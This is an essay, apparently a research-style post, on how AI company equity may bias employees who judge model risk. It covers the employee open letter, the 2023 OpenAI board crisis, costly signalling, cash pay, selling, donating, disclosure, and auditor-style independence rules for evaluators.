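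The financial cost of signing was probably tiny. Suppose the letter raised the chance of an industry-wide slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown would lower a share from $100 to $80. The expected loss is 20 cents a share, or $720 for a signer with 3,600 shares. Her signature was one of about 1,200, so on average it accounts for 60 cents of that. These numbers are invented, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, signing would cost her only $60.

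The letter was also easy to agree with. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or an immediate slowdown. He also thinks it proves that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what could follow. The broad wording weakens that conclusion, because someone who saw only a 5% chance of a dangerous acceleration could also sign, wanting a way to slow down just in case.

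The letter asked only for tools to pace AI development across all frontier companies, and shareholders have less to fear from that than from a pause by their own company alone. A petition asking Anthropic to delay its next model until it passed an outside evaluation would have been a much harder test of whether employees would put their own money at risk.

### When money and loyalty pointed the same way

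OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Their demand suited their finances, because his dismissal had put in doubt a tender offer that staff were waiting for, which valued the company at about $86 billion. He returned that week, and the sale later went ahead.

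Employees had reasons besides money to sign the letter, which critics have often cited as proof that money decided the matter. It may have for some people, but the board had also barely explained itself, and the signers accused its members of lacking competence, judgement and care for the company's mission and staff. Many employees admired Altman or feared that their work would collapse. Some told reporters afterwards that they had felt pressure from colleagues. Microsoft had offered to hire them at matching pay, so carrying out their threat to leave would not necessarily have ruined them.

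Ilya Sutskever's signature is hard to attribute to the tender offer, because he had supported the dismissal as a board member, presumably knowing about the sale, before he signed the letter and said he regretted his part. The near-unanimity also makes the effect of equity hard to measure. If half the staff had signed, researchers could have checked whether the signers held more units than the others. But more than nine in ten signed, so employees with large stakes and recent hires must mostly have done the same thing.

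The dispute was not a clear test of attitudes to safety either. The board had not told staff that a model was dangerous, so they weren't choosing between a known hazard and their money. But the dispute did show that employees with a shared financial interest can overturn a board's decision in less than a week. That matters at any company that relies on its board to stop an unsafe release.

### A former employee who can't stop thinking about his shares

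Andrew Ho, who publicly called AI companies overvalued just after leaving OpenAI in July 2026, described his equity very differently from Thomas. He told Roytburg that he kept thinking and "stressing" about his locked-up shares, which were a huge proportion of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs, which he said was "maybe for the best".

His doubts about valuations come from his view of the technology. He argues that AI has improved fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program. It is still poor at choosing experiments and recognising which results matter, so he doesn't expect it to take over AI research soon. The companies also borrow heavily to train each new model, and a small mistake in forecasting revenue could put one of them out of business. He thought the chipmakers Nvidia and Micron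 were benefiting most from the race.

Ho had good reason to pay attention to his shares, since he could not sell them and no longer had the job to distract him, but this did not make him optimistic. If anything, his case resembles the experiments by Hartzmark and colleagues, in which owners overreacted to bad news as well as good. He posted his advice to sell at about five in the morning, a day after a fall in technology shares had pushed the Nasdaq 100 into a correction. But he had already left to found a company based on the same view of what models can't do, so the bad week on the stock market is very unlikely to have caused his pessimism.

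### Is a costly warning more believable?

A costly signal is a statement or act that is more credible because the person who makes it loses something by doing so. One commenter on Carlsmith's post applied this idea to equity, arguing that a call for caution may carry more weight from someone who will lose money if others heed it. On this argument, an employee who gives up her shares to look impartial also loses a way to show that her warnings are sincere.

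The argument depends on how likely an insincere person is to do the same thing. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI researcher believes her work is very dangerous. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented probabilities to show how much each of three kinds of conduct should change his estimate.

| What the researcher does | Chance she would do it if she believes in the danger | Chance if she doesn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
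|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns before her shares vest | 5% | 0.5% | 81% |
| Warns the public and keeps her shares | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| The same, but the listener thinks warnings raise the share price | 40% | 40% | 30% |

Few believers resign, but resigning is so much rarer among everyone else that it is persuasive evidence of belief. In the last row, the listener learns nothing from the warning because he thinks a marketing department would produce the same one. Even the 81% is only his confidence that she is sincere, and she could still be wrong.

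Many people are in that last row. Another participant in the discussion replied that the costly signal doesn't convince the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is good for an AI company, and many think companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Coxon evidently expected this reaction, since he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that nearly everything he advocates would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the equity he is exposed to through his wife, but that he didn't expect everyone to be reassured.

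In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money in a pause, and asked whether he and his wife planned to sell the equity. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all of it, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

The participant who doubted the signal's effect on the public thought it could still work inside a company. An employee can tell colleagues that they should delay a release even though the delay will hurt her shares as well as theirs. They know what a delay costs, so they can see that her warning is not advertising. Holding shares could therefore make a risk evaluator more persuasive to the managers who decide on a release but less persuasive to the committee that later asks about it.

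### Why a few cases don't give an average

Coxon and Hubinger show that some people with a financial interest in an AI company will speak frankly about the danger, but their examples don't show how often equity keeps others quiet. If 50 employees in the industry issued costly warnings in a year, they would be half of those who thought a warning was needed if that group numbered 100, but only 1% if it numbered 5,000. The public would see the same 50 people in either case. Even if it knew how many had kept quiet, it would still have to work out how much of the silence was due to money and how much to loyalty, confidentiality or doubt.

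Conduct of this kind also shows more about what people are willing to say than about what they believe. An employee who privately thinks a model is dangerous must choose between following her conscience and protecting the value of her shares, and others may see what she chooses. An employee who has come to think the model is safe, partly because she wants it to be, never faces that choice because she has no warning to give.

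## Ways to remove or weaken the conflict

A company can address a risk evaluator's financial interest by paying her in cash, helping her sell or give away her shares, requiring her to disclose them, or asking someone without shares to judge its models. These measures address different problems. A contract can make equity conditional on silence, but equity can also tempt an employee to keep quiet without such a contract, change what she believes, or attract people who were already optimistic. A measure that makes an evaluator more candid may have no effect if she has sincerely come to think the model is safe.

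Most of the comparisons here use the evaluator from the earlier example, who owns 3,600 shares worth $100 each. If her report leads to a one-year pause, the share price falls to $60 and she loses $144,000.

### Cash pay for risk evaluators

Adam Scholl proposed the most direct remedy in a September 2024 forum post, which was to pay the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release in cash instead of equity. He wrote that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including these people. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people responsible for warning of danger could lose huge sums by doing so.

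An evaluator who had only ever received cash would lose nothing on shares if the company paused. She would have less reason to keep quiet or to hope that a worrying test result was a mistake. The company would also have no vested equity to threaten when she left. She could still fear for her salary or next promotion, and she would still work with colleagues whose wealth depended on the company.

Some replies to Scholl discussed the cost. One person estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand of them would cost an extra $600 million a year. Others pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. At the same rate, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. OpenAI's employees received an average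 of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, and even replacing that amount for 50 people would cost $75 million, which a company that raises tens of billions can easily afford.

A fair cash replacement for equity is hard to set. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 and took cash equal to the value of her options at the time would now have a tiny fraction of what colleagues who took equity have. If the company promised to make up the difference as the share price rose, she would in effect still hold equity. If it paid only the original value, the job would appeal most to people who thought the company was overvalued. Cash pay would then replace one selection effect with another, and evaluators might have longer AGI timelines than other employees.

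A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Scholl, when asked, said he meant a much smaller group than all staff. He wasn't sure who had the most influence over risk decisions, but named company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another participant said he would feel much more comfortable if no technical, policy or strategy employee had equity, because more people could then watch for danger without a stake in the answer. He thought this might be too expensive, though. Someone else warned that a special pay rule would make it harder to move in and out of evaluation work.

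Paying evaluation staff in cash doesn't remove the conflict created by shares they already own. If an engineer with $5 million of shares joins the evaluation team and the company pays her in cash from then on, she has almost the same conflict as before. A useful rule would have to cover those shares, and perhaps any she could expect to receive if she later returned to engineering.

One participant, who favoured cash pay overall, gave the best case he knew against it. An evaluator with shares stands to lose money when she recommends a pause, which makes her recommendation more credible. Her colleagues also regard her as an ordinary employee like themselves, so they may be more willing to accept a decision that costs them money. She may also be less likely to see herself as part of a rival camp of AI safety people. He thought normal equity would be fairly sensible if every evaluator were incorruptible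 and cared only about the good of the world.

Scholl replied that this got things backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk, and the company should then do what it had already committed to do at that level of risk. If the outcome depends on how loyal she seems or how much her warning cost her, the company's risk management is broken. The other participant agreed, but expected companies to have broken risk management for some time. He still concluded that, given how AI companies actually work, they should pay evaluators in cash. His worry about loyalty seems to be a reason to give evaluators firm authority over releases, so that they don't depend on their colleagues' goodwill.

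Joe Carlsmith, explaining why he had accepted Anthropic's equity for the time being, separated several policies that are easy to confuse:

- No employee of any frontier AI company holds equity.
- Safety staff receive cash, but their total pay matches that of other staff.
- Safety staff receive no equity and nothing to replace it.
- Companies change nothing, and safety staff come under informal pressure to refuse their equity.

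The last two would mean a large pay cut for safety work. Carlsmith thought that many strong AI researchers are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and that a pay cut would push them towards making models more capable. A company might end up with evaluators who are less biased but worse at finding problems. Paying safety staff an equal amount in cash avoids this, at least when they are hired.

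Another weakness of a rule that relies on volunteers is that the people most willing to refuse equity are probably not the ones it would have influenced most. But a few volunteers could still be useful. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who doubted that his shares affected him much, had seriously considered giving up all his equity so that, if a crisis came, outsiders could see that at least one employee had no equity to bias them. For that purpose, it matters who volunteers. One participant cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about Thomas refusing it, because he expected Carlsmith's impartiality to matter more to the public one day.

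### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

The participant who wanted to take equity away from all technical staff also suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that was safe and made life enormously better. An evaluator who held it would gain from a pause that prevented a disaster.

How much she would gain depends on how much danger the pause removes. Suppose her windfall is worth $1 million and a one-year pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 85%. Her expected payment rises by $50,000, while with ordinary shares the same pause would cost her $144,000. But if the pause removes only a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier example, her expected payment rises by $100.

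The pause would also delay her $1 million payment by a year. At an interest rate of 3%, that delay would cost her about $30,000, or $24,000 after allowing for the 20% chance that she never receives the payment. She would therefore still lose money by recommending a pause to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. The company could fix this by adding interest for every year of delay.

An employee who is paid only if her own company builds safe and enormously beneficial AI still has a reason to oppose letting a rival go first. Paying her whichever company builds it would remove that reason. But somebody would have to decide when AI had met that standard, possibly after years of argument, and money might no longer be much use by then.

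Windfall equity could also encourage motivated belief. Nearly everyone wants AI to turn out well, and holders would have another motive to believe that it will. The payment might make them more willing to act on a danger they recognised without making them better at recognising it.

Someone else proposed paying evaluators nothing until they could prove they were right, and then giving them a huge prize. Another participant objected that this would exclude good evaluators with no other income and make the rest easier to influence, since an unpaid expert is probably getting something from someone else. It would also give evaluators a financial reason to find danger. And if a pause prevented a catastrophe, there would be no proof that the evaluator had been right.

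### Selling and diversifying

An employee who already has shares can reduce her stake by selling. Under Anthropic's staged rules, the evaluator could sell 360 shares on the first day of trading and another 1,260 after the annual results, leaving her with 1,980. If the price were still $100, a pause would then cost her $79,200 instead of $144,000.

At a fast-growing company, however, she may have more money at stake even after selling shares. If the price doubled to $200, her remaining 1,980 shares would be worth $396,000, more than all 3,600 were worth at the start. She would probably receive new shares too. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that after 30 June 2026 the board approved about 91 million restricted stock units worth $5.8 billion. That would be more than $1 million each if spread evenly over 5,300 employees.

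Limits on sales can also leave the largest stakes almost untouched. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee with $5 million of shares could sell the full 20%, but one with $50 million could sell only 4%. Outsiders would probably most like to protect the judgement of employees with stakes that large.

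Selling shares to reduce the conflict has so far meant giving up large gains. The May 2025 buyback used the price from that March's funding round, which Protos puts at $5.61 a share. By 3 December 2026 the same share was worth $121.04. An evaluator who remembers colleagues missing a gain like that may be reluctant to sell at the next opportunity, even if she wants to be impartial.

If the evaluator sells shares and puts the proceeds into a fund that tracks the stock market, part of her money goes into chipmakers and cloud companies that also depend on AI. Government bonds would leave her less exposed to a pause. Borrowing against her shares instead of selling them would strengthen the conflict. Mint reports that Anthropic's staff may be able to do this to buy property. Suppose she borrowed $180,000 against her $360,000 of shares to buy a house, and the share price then fell to $60. She would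 have $216,000 of shares to cover the debt, and the lender might demand early repayment, so a pause would threaten her house as well as her savings.

A pre-arranged trading plan can spare an evaluator from repeatedly deciding whether to sell shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* quotes Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, who says that staff can't immediately change their plans in response to a headline. A company could require evaluators to have a plan that sells every share soon after it vests. They would still have a financial interest in their unvested shares. To remove that interest, the company would have to pay them in cash from the start.

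### Giving the shares away

Anthropic has encouraged its staff to give shares to charity by matching their donations with shares of its own. Employees with offer letters from before 17 May 2024 get the three-to-one match that Drake Thomas described, and those with later letters get a one-to-one match.

A pledge moves part of the loss from the employee to her charities, and the match increases the total loss. The table shows what the pause would cost the evaluator and her charities if they had not yet sold any pledged or matching shares.

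| What she does with her 3,600 shares | Her own loss | Her charities' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | $144,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| Sells 45% before the pause | $79,200 | $0 | $79,200 |
| Pledges half, with no match | $72,000 | $72,000 | $144,000 |
| Pledges half, matched three to one | $72,000 | $288,000 | $360,000 |
| Pledges a quarter, matched one to one | $108,000 | $72,000 | $180,000 |

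How strongly this affects her depends on how much she cares about the charities. Suppose she values a dollar for them as much as 10 cents of her own. With the three-to-one match, their $288,000 loss bothers her as much as losing $28,800 herself, and her combined loss of $100,800 is smaller than it would have been if she had kept everything. If she values their dollar at 40 cents, the combined loss is $187,200, which is larger than if she had kept everything, and the break-even point is 25 cents.

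With a three-to-one match, an employee who pledges one dollar of equity sends four to charity, so a pledge made purely to help the charity makes sense only if she values each of those four dollars at 25 cents or more. With a one-to-one match, the threshold is 50 cents. Above the threshold, the donated shares matter to her at least as much as the ones she gave up, so people who pledge purely to help their charities should generally have at least as large a stake in the share price as before. Tax relief and colleagues' approval can persuade people who care less about the charities to pledge, and for them a pledge may well weaken the conflict.

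A donor may also find it easier to justify protecting the share price. An employee who hesitates to recommend a pause because she wants a bigger house will probably recognise the motive as selfish. If she plans to give the money to malaria treatment or AI safety research, she can tell herself that the world is better off when the company does well, and she may be right.

The sums pledged to charity are now large enough to matter to whole causes. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Staff may have pledged about $23 billion, and the company's contribution could be about $53 billion. These estimates seem to use a share price of about $95, and every $10 change in that price changes the combined total by about $8 billion.

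Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and the fund's stake may grow by two percentage points if the company's value rises to more than 50% above its level at the listing, which requires a share price of about $124.50. On 3 December the price was less than $4 below that. Two percentage points would be roughly 340 million shares, worth about $42 billion at $124.50 each. Even an employee with no shares might want the price to rise by a few more dollars if she expected the fund to support causes she cared about.

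The founders would also keep large stakes after fulfilling their pledges. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, all seven have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price. The other 20% would be worth about $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each.

A gift removes more of the conflict if the charity receives the shares soon and sells them, because a pause can't reduce the proceeds after the sale. Staff donated some shares in August 2026, and Protos reports that Anthropic matched those donations in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, so most of the promised money will depend on the share price at least until then.

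Donations can also spread the conflict to outsiders. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the donated money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donations. The public may rely on some of those groups to criticise Anthropic. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors who fund such work through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes their own financial interest in the shares, but charities that hope to receive the money still have an interest in the shares' value.

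### Disclosure

Telling people about a stake costs little and leaves it exactly the same size. It asks the listener to allow for the bias.

Holden Karnofsky has disclosed his interest many times. In a statement that a reader later quoted in comments on his move to the Carnegie Endowment, he said he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has said he regularly opens meetings by mentioning this interest in case the other person doesn't know. He also said his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity.

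Readers didn't always find Karnofsky's disclosures clear enough. He once edited a post to state outright that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic, which he had expected readers to assume. He declined to say how much because he didn't think they needed the amount to interpret his views. He also objected when people inferred from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular question, and said such guesses had been wrong more than once.

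*Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* leaves readers to decide how to weigh the conflict, but they can't tell how large any bias is just from knowing that the conflict exists. In forecasts of when AGI will arrive, they may not even know the bias's direction, since a shareholder can gain or lose from an early arrival. It would help to know how much of a person's wealth is at stake and when they can sell. A committee learns much more from a researcher who says that AI shares make up 85% of her savings and that she can't sell until spring than from one who says only that she owns some.

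Disclosure can also make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely gave each participant a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

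Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who had not been told. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned.

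An AI researcher who has seen an unreleased model is in a similar position to the adviser, because she knows more about the model than the committee questioning her. If she discloses her shares, she may feel freer to call the model safe, while the committee doesn't know how much to discount her opinion. But she also has a reputation to protect and may have to face the same committee again, whereas the advisers were strangers giving advice about coins. The experiment is mainly about what people choose to say, and it gives no reason to think that disclosure corrects a sincere but mistaken belief.

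Disclosure may work better when people can still avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in experiments that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. A company could ask each evaluator to publish her stake before she accepts a new grant, while she can still choose cash.

Karnofsky also limited his power over decisions that the conflict could influence. His position at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants, and when he was first considering work on safety standards, he thought he might only advise, or might have to stay out of the field altogether. He later joined Anthropic, where avoiding the conflict this way is much harder. A professor can recuse herself from a few decisions about a company and still do most of her job, but an evaluator employed by an AI company would have to recuse herself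 from all of her work, because it all affects her employer's share price.

### Judges without shares

Auditors have faced this problem for much longer. Under US securities rules, an accountant is not independent if she, her spouse or her dependants own any shares in a company she audits. The ban covers the audit team, the people who supervise it, and the other partners in the lead partner's office, but not every employee of the accounting firm.

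The auditors' rule avoids some of the difficulties raised in the replies to Scholl. It defines the group by role and closeness to the decision, and it covers existing shares as well as future pay, so an auditor has to sell before she starts. The rule would also have stopped Karnofsky from auditing Anthropic because of his wife's shares, however openly he disclosed them.

Even a strict rule needs enforcement. An investigation published by the Securities and Exchange Commission in January 2000 found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Nearly half of the firm's partners reported at least one. Many breaches involved investments, and some people probably hadn't realised that a fund or account they held was linked to a client. Evaluators with savings in technology funds could easily make the same mistake.

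A ban on shares also does not remove the influence of fees. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, received about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids auditors to sell many other services to their clients and requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years. It also bars a firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers has just come from the firm's audit team.

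In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see far more than an ordinary outside tester without depending on the company for their careers. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own.

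It isn't yet clear how either company's evaluators will be paid or whether they may own AI shares. The auditors' experience suggests that evaluators have a reason to please an AI company that chooses them, pays their organisation and can replace them after a critical report, even if they own none of its shares. A government fee or a common fund paid for by all the companies would weaken that pressure. If the money comes from foundations with large holdings of Anthropic shares, some of the original conflict returns.

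Embedded evaluators may also hope for a job at the company, which would come with a valuable equity grant. Making them wait a year or two before taking one would help, though it might deter good candidates from becoming evaluators. They will also work beside the company's staff, who could influence their views more than money does. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit this influence, but they would leave each company just as they came to understand how it worked.

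Overseers' authority matters as much as their independence. The "financially disinterested trustees" who choose most of Anthropic's directors don't test models, and Zvi thinks their trust looks suited to governing a company rather than to AI safety. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, might know exactly what is wrong with a model while executives with billions of dollars in shares decide what to do about it.

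Scholl's suggestion that the company decide its response in advance would help with this. Before testing a model, the company could publish which results would stop a release, so executives couldn't set the threshold after seeing how much a delay would cost. The participant who raised the loyalty objection thought such rules were somewhat tricky to get right even in good conditions, but agreed that a company could get reasonably close.
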